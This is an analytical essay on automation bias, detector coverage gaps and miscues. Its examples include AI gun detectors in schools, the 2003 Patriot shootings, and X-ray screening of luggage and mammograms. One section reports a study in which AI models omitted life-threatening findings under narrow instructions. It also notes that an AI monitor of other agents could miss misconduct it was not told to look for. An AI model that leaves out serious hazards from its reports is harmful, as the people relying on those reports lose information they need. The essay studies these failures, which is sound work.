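Checking for events the detector missed is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the value of whatever else the operator could do in that time. Raising the detector's hit rate from 90% to 99% cuts the share of events it misses from 10% to 1%, so each check is worth a tenth as much. An operator who responds by checking less often is using the detector sensibly, because checking as often as before would waste attention that could do more good elsewhere.

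The school's original arrangement, with only the outdoor cameras connected to the detector, shows how a count of misses can mislead. Suppose the cameras capture 100 gun incidents, 50 outdoors and 50 indoors. The detector flags 90% of the outdoor incidents, and the guard confirms every alert. The guard can also watch 20 feeds at a time and catches 60% of the unflagged incidents on those feeds.

| Feeds the guard watches | Found by the detector | Found by the guard | Total |
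|---|---|---|---|
| 20 indoor | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| 10 indoor, 10 outdoor | 45 | 16.5 | 61.5 |
| 20 outdoor | 45 | 3 | 48 |

The best plan is to ignore the outdoor feeds completely. A guard who follows it will miss all five outdoor guns that the detector fails to flag, and an investigator who looked only at those five would find an omission rate of 100%. The guard would look like Dana, even though a guard who shifted any attention outdoors would have missed more additional guns elsewhere than they caught there.

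Merritt and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from errors, because the errors are what complacency is supposed to explain. Eye tracking avoids this circularity by measuring where people look. To judge whether people are looking where they should, researchers also need to calculate the best way of monitoring and compare people's behavior with it.

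Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and found that students in the first experiment checked 93.5% of them. As the session went on, students saved effort by dropping readings that were helpful but not essential. They checked 91% of the essential readings when verification was hardest, compared with 98% for the simplest faults. Measured against a complete check of every diagnosis, which the researchers had told them to do, most people were only slightly complacent. This standard doesn't account for whether a complete check was always worth the time.

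*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, because it assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The results of applying the model to data from an earlier experiment did not clearly support either side. The best way of monitoring was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, so high reliability did not justify looking less in that task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

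The 1999 experiment had no calculated optimum, so it cannot prove that the aided students were complacent. But it does make it harder to believe that they sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick. The students knew that the gauges were always right, and the unaided group had shown that it was possible to watch the gauges while tracking the target. The shift should also have improved the aided students' tracking, but there was no significant difference between the groups. A small improvement could have gone undetected.

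Defenders of the idea can also concede that the operator may be acting rationally. According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that favouring manual tasks over a reliable automated one may be rational, but note that doing so can delay or prevent the discovery of a failure. The guard who ignores the outdoor feeds has done nothing wrong, but five guns still go unnoticed. If told to be more careful, the guard would only miss guns indoors instead. To prevent those misses, the school would have to connect more cameras, improve the detector or hire a second guard.

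Few sites could calculate the optimal level of monitoring for their own operators, because they seldom know their detector's hit rate. An investigator can usually show that an operator didn't look at a feed, but will find it much harder to show that the operator should have.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known field case of commission error is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. On 2 April, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and a crew shot it down, killing the pilot.

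A British Ministry of Defence inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, blamed equipment and training as well as the battery crew's judgement. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's check for friendly aircraft. The battery also lacked the communications links to give its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them about generic threats rather than how to recognise a false alarm.

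In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger some of them.

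The Tornado case is a less clear example of commission error than Emil's call to the police. Emil had a picture of a clarinet in front of him, while the Patriot crew had a track that the software had classified as a missile, no reply identifying it as friendly, and very little time. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

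Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, fear that people who operate nuclear warning systems could surrender their judgement to the software in a crisis. They also point out that automation often lacks the human flexibility to respond to events in their broader context. The Patriot crew could not make up for this because missing communications links left them with little more context than the software had.

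## Coverage gaps and what a detector's silence means

An operator can check every alert carefully and still miss an event in a coverage gap, because the detector cannot report it. Whether a limit counts as a gap also depends on what people believe about the detector's coverage. A restroom without cameras is a gap if the head teacher thinks the detector covers the whole school, but not if the head teacher knows it doesn't and sends staff to check. A school can therefore close a gap by extending the detector or by telling people where it does not work.

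### Kinds of gap

Some places have no camera. Schools normally keep cameras out of restrooms for privacy, so if a student takes out a gun there, the software receives no image of it. A room with a camera can also have blind spots, such as behind a pillar or outside the camera's field of view.

Other places have a camera, but the detector does not analyse its feed. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reports that four of the state's 24 public school systems were using software to look for weapons in camera feeds. They typically put the software on only some of a school's cameras, and licences cost $100 to $300 per camera per year. At the invented school, connecting the 20 indoor cameras would cost $2,000 to $6,000 a year in licences. Someone walking past could not tell these unconnected cameras from the connected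 ones.

Every detector is also limited to certain kinds of event. A walk-through scanner can find a gun hidden in a bag, which video software cannot, but it works only at the entrance where it stands, and whether it finds smaller knives depends on its sensitivity settings. A gunshot detector picks up the sound or infrared flash of gunfire, so it cannot detect a gun until someone fires it.

An outage leaves a period without coverage. Two Maryland school systems told the Maryland Center for School Safety that their AI scanners often needed repairs, and one was taking spare parts from broken units. Detectors that send alerts over a school's network can't deliver them when that network is down. A guard will probably notice a blank monitor, but may not notice that the analysis software has crashed while the cameras keep recording. Attackers can also cause outages, as Hamas did at the Gaza barrier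 on 7 October 2023.

An alert threshold can hide events even when all the equipment is working. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's software estimates how likely it is that an object is a threat, and the company's staff review the alerts that meet a set threshold. A pistol at the far end of a large room takes up few pixels and may never score high enough for review. Lowering the threshold would catch more distant pistols but also flag more harmless objects, such as clarinets. Baltimore County has connected more than 7,000 cameras to the software, and one extra false alert per camera per month would give reviewers about 230 more pictures a day.

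### Telling a gap from a miss

A coverage gap is a lasting limit on what a detector can catch, whereas a miss is an error in a single case. One way to tell them apart is to estimate how many alerts the detector would raise if the same event happened 100 times in similar conditions.

| What went wrong | Example | Alerts in 100 repeats | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A student carries a gun past an unconnected camera | 0 | Connecting the camera, or having a guard watch it |
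| Detector's miss | A student carries a gun past a connected camera, and the software happens not to flag it | About 90 | Better software or a lower threshold |
| Operator's failure to see | The software flags the gun, and the guard takes it for an umbrella | About 90 | A clearer picture, training or more time |

A single incident often fits more than one row. Undark reports that in 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through a school's AI scanners and, according to police, later attacked a classmate with it. This was a coverage gap if the scanners, at the settings the school used, would nearly always let such a knife through, and a miss if they would usually catch it. Only repeated tests with similar knives could show which it was.

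Low scores need the same kind of test. A pistol that scores low in one blurred frame is a miss, but if every pistol more than 20 metres away scores low, the detector has a coverage gap at the far end of the room.

Gaps and operators' errors can also occur together. Suppose a guard has the live feed from an unconnected corridor camera on a monitor but doesn't look at it because there has been no alert. The school has a coverage gap, and if a student walks past that camera with a gun, the guard makes an omission error. Dana also ignored a feed, but that camera was connected to a detector that catches most guns there, while this guard is relying on a detector that will never catch any in the corridor. Researchers have used still images to study a related error, in which people overlook targets outside the area that a cue marks.

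### How much a quiet detector should reassure

An operator who receives no alert cannot tell from that alone whether nothing happened, the detector missed something, or something happened in a coverage gap. The operator can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how reassuring the lack of an alert should be.

Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the prior probability, the chance of an event in a given period before anyone knows whether there was an alert.
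- *c* is the share of events that fall within the detector's coverage.
- *s* is the detector's hit rate for the events it covers.
- *f* is its false alarm rate, the chance of an alert in a period without an event.

An event raises an alert only if the detector both covers it and catches it, which has a probability of *c* × *s*. It therefore passes without an alert with probability 1 − *cs*. A period without an event passes quietly with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that an event has happened, given that there was no alert, is

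P(event | silence) = p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose intruders enter a site on one night in 1,000. The detector covers 60% of intrusions, catches 90% of those it covers, and almost never raises a false alarm. In a million nights there would be 1,000 intrusions. The detector would cover 600 and flag 540 of them, leaving 460 intrusions among the 999,460 nights without an alarm. The probability of an intrusion on such a night is therefore about 0.00046.

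An operator who assumes full coverage expects the detector to flag 900 of the 1,000 intrusions and miss 100, and so estimates the risk on a quiet night at 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of 4.6.

Both risks are small, but the error could change a decision. If the site is considering whether to keep its night patrol, the operator will say that a quiet detector cuts the risk of an intrusion by 90%, when the correct figure is 54%. The average also hides the fact that 400 of the 460 unreported intrusions happen in the gap, where the lack of an alert is no evidence. A patrol should therefore spend most of its time there.

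Raising the detector's hit rate from 90% to 99% would lower the true risk on a quiet night only from 0.00046 to 0.00041, because the 400 intrusions in the gap would remain undetected. But an operator who assumes full coverage would then estimate the risk at 0.00001, which is too low by a factor of 41. Extending coverage from 60% to 90% with the old detector would do more, cutting the true risk to 0.00019.

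False alarms hardly affect the comparison. If the detector raised one on 10% of nights without an intrusion, the risk on a quiet night would rise slightly, to 0.00051, because there would be fewer quiet nights. The operator's estimate would still be too low by a factor of 4.6.

In practice, *c* is the hardest number to find. It is a share of events, not of cameras or floor space. A site that connects half its cameras might cover 90% of intrusions if nearly all intruders come through the main gate, or almost none if they climb the back fence. Past incidents are a biased guide because the site is less likely to learn about those that happened in a gap.

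### When intruders choose the uncovered places

The 60% figure assumes that intruders choose their routes without regard to the detector. Some may find out which places it covers and avoid them. If half of them do, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The next table keeps the other numbers the same, including the operator's belief that the risk is 0.0001.

| Intruders who avoid the covered places | Share of events covered (*c*) | True risk on a quiet night | Operator's estimate is too low by |
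|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.00046 | 4.6 times |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.00073 | 7.3 times |
| All | 0 | 0.00100 | 10 times |

If all intruders avoid the covered places, the risk of an intrusion on a night without alerts is the same as it would be with no detector. A test that sends people past connected cameras would not reveal the problem, because the detector would still flag nine out of ten of them.

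The detector may also deter some intruders, which lowers *p*. If it halves the number of intrusions and half of the remaining intruders avoid it, the risk on a quiet night is about 0.00037, lower than before anyone reacted to the detector. Seven Maryland school systems reported that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some described a strong deterrent effect. But the Maryland Center for School Safety also cites national research that found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation.

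Keeping a detector's coverage secret makes it harder for people to avoid. School systems in Maryland have handled publicity differently, from issuing press releases about their camera-based detectors to no longer advertising them. But secrecy can keep staff from learning which cameras the software analyses, in which case they cannot know where the lack of an alert gives them no information.

Attackers can also stay out of coverage without knowing anything about the detector, because hiding a gun from teachers also hides it from the cameras. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, said that many attackers hide their weapon in a bag or jacket and in most cases take it out just before using it.

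### The Antioch High School shooting

Omnilert and the school district disagree about why the detector raised no alert before a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School on 22 January 2025. In its fullest account, a statement to WPLN News, the company said that officials had chosen to run gun detection on about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room from where the student fired. The company believes he kept the pistol hidden until he was in the cafeteria.

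Within a day of the shooting at Antioch High School, Metro Nashville Public Schools spokesman Sean Braisted told reporters that the shooter was too far away for the system to detect his gun, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible and that the software had not failed to recognise it.

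If the camera was pointing elsewhere, the school could have turned it or connected another one. If the pistol was in the picture but too small for the software to recognise, the school needed a closer or sharper camera, or a lower detection threshold. Both sides have an interest in their version, since Omnilert is defending a lawsuit and the district's explanation draws attention to the software's range rather than to the officials' choice of cameras.

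The cafeteria camera later flagged guns that police officers had drawn, which Omnilert cites as proof that the system was working. Those detections make an outage unlikely, but they do not show whether the software could have recognised a pistol where the student was standing. The company also says that a person watching the feed could not have seen the gun. That would be true of the one connected camera if it was pointing elsewhere, but a person might have seen the gun on an unconnected camera.

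Even complete camera coverage might not have helped. Fraser told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a weapon, so the 17-second shooting could have been over by then. The district's director, Adrienne Battle, told the school board that an alert probably would not have made a difference, because police officers stationed at the school reached the cafeteria within two minutes of the student drawing his gun (Tennessee Firefly, *Antioch High School students taking part in metal detection pilot program*). If Omnilert is right that the student hid the pistol until he reached the cafeteria, the most important gap was that the system could not detect hidden guns.

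The district has since dealt with both gaps by connecting Omnilert's software to more cameras and installing Evolv scanners at its middle and high schools to look for hidden weapons. Evolv also made the scanners that the student in Utica walked through with a knife.

### What people at Antioch knew about the limits

By Omnilert's account, district or school officials chose which cameras to connect, so at least those officials must have known that the software did not analyse every feed. When the system went live, the district announced that it was operating throughout its schools, according to WTVF's *A new security system to protect students is officially installed*. The report mentioned a near-zero rate of false positives, but not that a gun had to be visible or that only some cameras might be running the software. The district's announcement was accurate, but a parent could easily have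 taken it to mean that the detector covered the whole building.

The misunderstanding continued after the shooting. WTVF's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting* described the software as drawing a box around a possible concealed firearm, but the software cannot detect concealed firearms.

According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, Braisted told NBC News after the shooting that the district's system would not work "in every instance, in every spot". He told Musa that it would have helped in attacks where the attacker came from outside or walked the halls with a weapon in view, such as the one at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023. His statements suggest that the district understood by then which attacks the system could help with, but they don't show that it understood this when it bought the system.

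None of these accounts shows what the district told teachers or the police officers stationed at Antioch, or whether the detector had made any of them less watchful. The shooting is therefore good evidence of a coverage gap but not of automation bias. The district might have installed scanners or metal detectors earlier without the gun detector, but the accounts do not establish that either.

A lawsuit may reveal more. On 1 May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whom the attacker shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports his lawyers' claim that Omnilert knew or should have known that the system could fail because of a camera's position or angle, the distance to the weapon, poor lighting or a hidden gun. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection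 company* reports that they also allege Omnilert advertised "unparalleled reliability" and removed the phrase from its website after the shooting. Omnilert had not yet answered these allegations in court when it gave WPLN News its statement.

### AI models that omit what nobody asked for

A gun detector's coverage depends on what its makers trained it to find. A general-purpose AI model can describe almost any picture or text, but what it reports can depend on its instructions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) found that such models often leave out serious hazards when their instructions concern something else, even though they report the same hazards when asked an open question.

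Shin calls this difference the inattentional gap, by analogy with inattentional blindness in people. For each test item, R is 1 if the model reports the hazard and 0 if it does not, and

gap = R(open instruction) − R(narrow instruction).

The estimate counts only items where the model reports the hazard under the open instruction. This excludes hazards that the model cannot recognise at all, which would be ordinary misses.

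The main experiment used 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. Shin gave four models three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. With the first instruction, all four models reported the life-threatening problem almost every time.

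| Model | Reported the danger in a detailed nodule work-up | Reported it when told to mention only the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% |

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiment also missed the gorilla because of their instructions, which were to count passes. The parallel is incomplete because those people said afterwards that they had not noticed the gorilla, while Shin measured only what the models wrote. The zeros in the last column are unsurprising, since the instruction prohibited mentioning anything else. The detailed work-up is the more informative test because its instruction did not rule out a warning. An operator who receives only the model's report will not learn of the hazard from it, whether the model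 failed to register the hazard or left it out.

Shin also tested three more capable models on 24 of the descriptions. With the two narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the danger in 83% to 96% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0% to 9%, and GPT-5 in none. Many of GPT-5's answers were empty, leaving only nine usable comparisons for the detailed work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction. The contrast with Opus 4.8 still suggests that greater capability alone does not remove the gap and that how a company trains its models may matter more.

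The omissions were less common when the hazard was more striking. In 36 driving scenarios, Shin told the original four models to report the status of the vehicle ahead. The models mentioned a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases.

In another experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. Two of the 12 images turned out to be duplicates and two were not X-rays, but excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

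Testing a model only on its assigned task would not reveal these omissions. When Shin repeated the chest-scan experiment, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases but left out the life-threatening finding in 80%. The omission rate in the original experiment was 92%. The drop may be partly because the AI models that judged the answers read only the first 1,500 characters of each in the original experiment but read the full answers in the repeat.

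A site could create the same kind of gap by instructing a capable model to watch its cameras for guns, since the model might then not report a fire. A company that uses one AI model to monitor other AI agents could do the same by naming only one kind of misconduct to look for. In the calculation for a quiet detector, a narrower instruction lowers *c* but not necessarily *s*.

Shin added a second model, with an open-ended instruction to look for critical findings that the first had omitted. The second model identified the danger in all 24 cases where GPT-4o mini had left it out, but it also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases with no such danger. At that rate, a site with one real hazard in every 1,000 images would get about 125 false alerts for each real hazard.

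The study is a single-author preprint that tested only AI models. Shin built the descriptions from templates and used AI models to judge the answers. Shin expects a model's omissions and an operator's complacency to compound each other, but did not test whether people reading a narrow report would find the missing hazard themselves. A narrow question can also mislead people without any AI. In one case Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. To measure the combined effect of omissions and complacency, researchers would have to give operators the same images with a narrow AI report, an open one or none, and compare how many hazards each group found.

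## Missed targets outside the area the system highlights

When software marks the wrong part of an image, people can become more likely to miss a target elsewhere in it. Researchers call such a mark a miscue. At the invented school, the detector would produce a miscue if it put a box around one student's clarinet while another student in the same picture held a gun. An operator who looked only at the box would correctly dismiss the clarinet but miss the gun.

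Researchers have mostly studied this problem with still images, such as X-rays of luggage and breasts.

### Airport screeners and an explosives detector

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport. They analysed the results of 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed every trial. Each screener examined 534 colour X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives, and had 15 seconds to pass or reject each bag. To reject a bag, the screener had to click on the object that looked prohibited.

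A simulated detector drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, but did not look for guns or knives. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and raised 32 false alarms, a rate of 7%. These rates are realistic for airport equipment. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the false alarms appeared.

| Contents of the bag | Number of bags | Framed, false-alarm group | Framed, miscue group | Framed, mixed group |
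|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 64 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Gun | 32 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Knife | 32 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Nothing prohibited | 406 | 32 | 0 | 16 |

The screeners knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates, and they knew that a frame could mark one part of a bag while a gun or knife was in another. They had also practised on 66 bags, with feedback after each.

Knife detection was still about 8 percentage points lower with miscues. The false-alarm group found significantly more knives than either other group, though the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). Differences for guns were smaller, and only the mixed group found significantly fewer guns than the false-alarm group.

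The miscues did not significantly affect how well the screeners found bombs. The three groups found 93%, 92% and 90% of them. The miscues also did not affect how much the screeners said they trusted the detector. Their trust ratings averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale in every group.

A detector for explosives can interfere with the search for knives because the same screener has to look for both. A frame around a laptop does not indicate whether there is a knife in the side pocket, but the time and attention the screener gives the laptop are not available for the pocket. Knives are also harder to find than guns because they are smaller and vary more in shape. Finding one takes a more careful search, which a distraction can more easily disrupt.

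Screeners in the miscue group had good reason to search framed bags harder. Of their 80 framed bags, 32 (40%) had a gun or knife outside the frame, while only 7% of their unframed bags contained one. Every wrong frame meant there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Nobody told the screeners this, but they could have learned it from the practice bags. Huegli and colleagues think that some did, because this group was less likely than the others to accept a wrong alarm. Even so, the miscue group found fewer knives than people whose frames never appeared on a knife bag.

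The 8-point drop may understate how much a miscue impairs the search of a single bag. The detection rates seem to cover all 32 knives, but only half of those bags had a miscue in the miscue group. If the miscues did not affect detection in the unframed bags, knife detection must have fallen by about 16 points in the framed ones. The mixed group's result is harder to explain, since it did about as badly with half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that inconsistent errors are harder to adapt to. In that group, a wrong frame sometimes appeared on a bag with a hidden weapon and sometimes on a bag without one.

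At an airport, however, far fewer than half of all knives would be in a bag with a false frame. If a working detector puts a false frame on 7% of bags with knives, and each false frame lowers detection by 16 points, the overall loss is only about 1 point. A false frame could reduce detection more at airports than in the experiment, because people generally miss more targets when targets are rare. In the experiment, 24% of bags contained something prohibited, compared with about 2% to 4% at airports, even counting the test images that employers insert.

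The scoring also counted some misses that might not matter in practice. A screener who mistook the framed laptop for a bomb and rejected the bag got no credit for the knife. At an airport, that bag would go to a second screener, who might open it and find the knife.

### Comparisons with people who had no aid

All the airport screeners had the detector, so the experiment shows that miscues do more harm than ordinary false alarms, but not whether people would have found more knives without it. Research on breast screening comes closer to answering that question.

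In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues asked 20 professional film readers to examine X-rays from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and decide which women to recall for further tests. Software had marked areas that might be cancerous, but the researchers deliberately chose cases in which it often failed. It had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places.

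The readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. The researchers kept the new cases as similar to the earlier ones as they could in other ways, so that readers would not notice how much worse the software performed and change how they used it.

Readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, much lower than the researchers expected. To test whether the cancers that the software missed were also hard for people to see, the researchers showed the same X-rays without the marks to 19 other readers. These readers detected significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

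The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers without the software may have been better. Their qualifications suggest otherwise, since only six of the 19 were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 who had the software. But only 11 of the 19 had taken part in the earlier trial, and the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The lower overall detection rate also does not show that the software reduces detection in normal use, when it missed far fewer cancers.

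Other experiments found similar harm in people with no professional experience. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues trained volunteers to look for cancers in breast X-rays with the help of software. The software had benefits, but when it was wrong, the volunteers missed many cancers and raised many false alarms. In a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searched greyscale X-rays of luggage for knives. According to Huegli and colleagues, correct cues helped the students, especially when the aid was highly reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the cues marked the wrong place.

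That effect is much larger than the one in the airport experiment. Huegli and colleagues suggest that colour images made their screeners' task easier. The kind of aid may also help explain the difference. Goh's aid looked for knives, so a student could take the marked object for the knife and consider the job done. The airport screeners knew that a frame could only mean a bomb, so they had less reason to think it showed whether there was a knife.

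Not every comparison shows harm. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 military personnel trained to find threats on sonar images of the seabed. Each image set contained five targets of the main type and five of other types. Well-rested operators found 79.4% of the main targets with an aid that circled possible ones, and 78.7% without it. Smith and colleagues conclude that the aid neither harmed nor improved detection.

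The aid looked only for the main type of target, so the other five targets in each set were like the knives at the airport. The detection rates exclude those five, and they do not separate the main targets that the aid circled from those it missed. An unchanged average could therefore hide a gain on circled targets and a loss on uncircled ones. For example, if the aid circled four of the five main targets, and operators found 85% of the circled ones but only 57% of the uncircled ones, the average would still be 79.4%. The aid's true hit rate is secret, so nobody outside the project can tell whether something like this happened.

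The operators also had up to three hours for each session and took about an hour and a half on average, which is enough time to examine a false circle and still search everything around it. The airport screeners, by contrast, took about three and a half seconds to find a typical bomb.

### How a cue can cause a miss

One explanation is that a conspicuous mark captures people's attention whether or not they intend to look at it, leaving less for the rest of the picture. Huegli and colleagues report that in a 2012 experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, eye tracking showed that people mainly inspected the marked areas. This alone does not prove that the marks did harm, because it is sensible to look first at the areas a good detector marks. But attention capture would explain why miscues affected searches for knives more than searches for guns, since other research has found that conspicuous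 distractions impair difficult searches the most.

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments by Yeh and others with military augmented reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view. When the headset cued one possible target, people were less likely to detect other, high-priority threats that had no cue. A review of aircraft displays that project information onto the pilot's forward view found a similar drop in detection of events that the display did not show.

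Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that marks on a breast X-ray also cover some of the tissue, which may hide the overall patterns that help people recognise cancer.

Another possibility is that people stop searching too early. Radiologists call one version of this satisfaction of search, where a person finds one target and stops before finding the next. A cue might have the same effect if people take the marked object for the target, or assume that the software has found everything worth finding. Huegli and colleagues suggest that their miscues had this effect. They note that people are especially likely to miss a second target after finding a first when the two look different, as a knife and a bomb do.

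Warden and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the temptation to stop. They asked 56 students to search a room for one of 48 objects made from toy bricks. In a standard model of such a search, a person inspects one object after another until the target turns up, which on average takes

search time = a + nT/2,

where *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time needed to inspect each one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. Warden and colleagues estimate *T* at about 0.4 seconds, so the inspections take about 9.6 seconds on average. A cue that points straight to the target reduces this to a single inspection, or 0.4 seconds. But to be sure that nothing else in the room matters, a person has to inspect all 48 objects, which takes 19 seconds. Anyone who did that after every cue would take longer than someone who had no cue and stopped at the target.

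For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, the target was not in the room, and the cue indicated an object that resembled it. The correct response was to select a block that meant "not present". With an arrow pointing to the object, accuracy was 89% when the cue was right and 13% when it was wrong, compared with about 65% without any cue. Warden and colleagues report an error rate of about 92% for wrong location cues (the arrow and a small map), although the arrow's accuracy figure implies 87% for the arrow alone.

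A third kind of cue kept a picture of the target in view without showing where the target was. Accuracy with this cue fell less, from 80% to 43%. The students had to keep searching and comparing objects with the picture, which gave them more chance to notice a difference.

These were commission errors. The 92% shows how readily people end a search at the object a cue points to, but it does not measure how often a cue makes people miss other targets, because there were no real targets elsewhere. The students took longer to respond when the cue was wrong, so they were not following it completely blindly.

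Airport screeners in the groups with miscues were not significantly quicker or slower to decide about bags with guns and knives. Stopping the search early should have made them quicker, but the time spent checking a false frame could have cancelled out the time saved. The average decision time also includes bags without frames. Eye tracking, which Huegli and colleagues recommend for future work, could show whether screeners looked at the knife without recognising it or never looked there.

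People may also treat an unmarked area as cleared by the software. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that people can reasonably learn to do this. A sensitive detector marks most real targets along with many harmless objects, so an unmarked area seldom contains a target, and people search it less.

In the airport experiment, a missing frame was good evidence that a bag contained no bomb. Twelve per cent of all bags contained one, but only 16 of the 454 unframed bags (3.5%) did. A missing frame was no evidence that a bag contained no knife, because in the false-alarm group 7% of unframed bags contained one, compared with 6% of all bags. Knives were in a coverage gap, even though the detector had examined every part of every image.

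A person can also search the unmarked areas thoroughly and still miss a target because they require more evidence there before reporting one. A film reader who cannot call back every woman with a doubtful X-ray may call back only the borderline cases that the software marks. In signal detection terms, searching less reduces sensitivity, while requiring more evidence makes the criterion stricter. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 figure of 52% is only a hit rate, so it is not enough to tell which of these happened.

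Some of the cancers in the breast-screening study were on X-rays with no marks at all, and of these explanations, only this one could apply to them. There was no mark to capture readers' attention or give them a reason to stop searching, but readers could still have taken the absence of marks as reassurance.

In one experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched an image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw both at once, and raised no more false alarms. This fits all of the explanations, because a mark that has not yet appeared cannot attract the eye, end the search or make the rest of the image seem safe.

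### Whether the screeners were complacent

Huegli and colleagues reject complacency as the explanation for their results. Their screeners recognised many of the miscues and accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones. They also found most of the bombs that the detector missed. A screener who accepted all 48 correct alarms and found 90% to 93% of the 64 bombs must have found 10 to 12 of the 16 that had no frame, and one who rejected some correct alarms would have had to find more to reach the same total. Huegli and colleagues add that people cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

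This last argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only how people respond to an alarm. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when a system alerts, from reliance, not acting when it does not. The detector was right about 60% of the bags it framed, but 96% of the bags it left unframed contained no bomb. A screener could have been properly sceptical of the frames and still have relied too much on their absence. Screeners found many of the unframed bombs, which is better evidence against complacency.

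A screener can also recognise a miscue, correctly deciding that the framed laptop is not a bomb, and then pass the bag without finding the knife. Some screeners may have seemed to recognise miscues only because they noticed the weapon. Huegli and colleagues counted screeners as complying only if they clicked on the framed object, so anyone who clicked on the weapon instead did not comply, whatever they thought of the laptop.

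Alberdi and colleagues' 2009 paper reports that the harmful effects of the breast-screening software could also occur among film readers who said they mistrusted it. It suggests several reasons other than laziness or blind faith. Examining false marks leaves less time for the rest of the image. A correct mark among several obviously false ones may look false too. Readers may also rely on software they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better information.

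False marks may sometimes help people detect threats. Smith and colleagues cite a luggage experiment by Chavaillaz and others in which people detected threats more accurately when the aid's false alarms fell on objects that looked clearly unlike the threats. Perhaps obvious mistakes reminded people to keep checking. In the undersea experiment, well-rested operators accepted about 27% of wrong cues and rejected about 22% of correct ones, so they neither followed the aid blindly nor ignored it.

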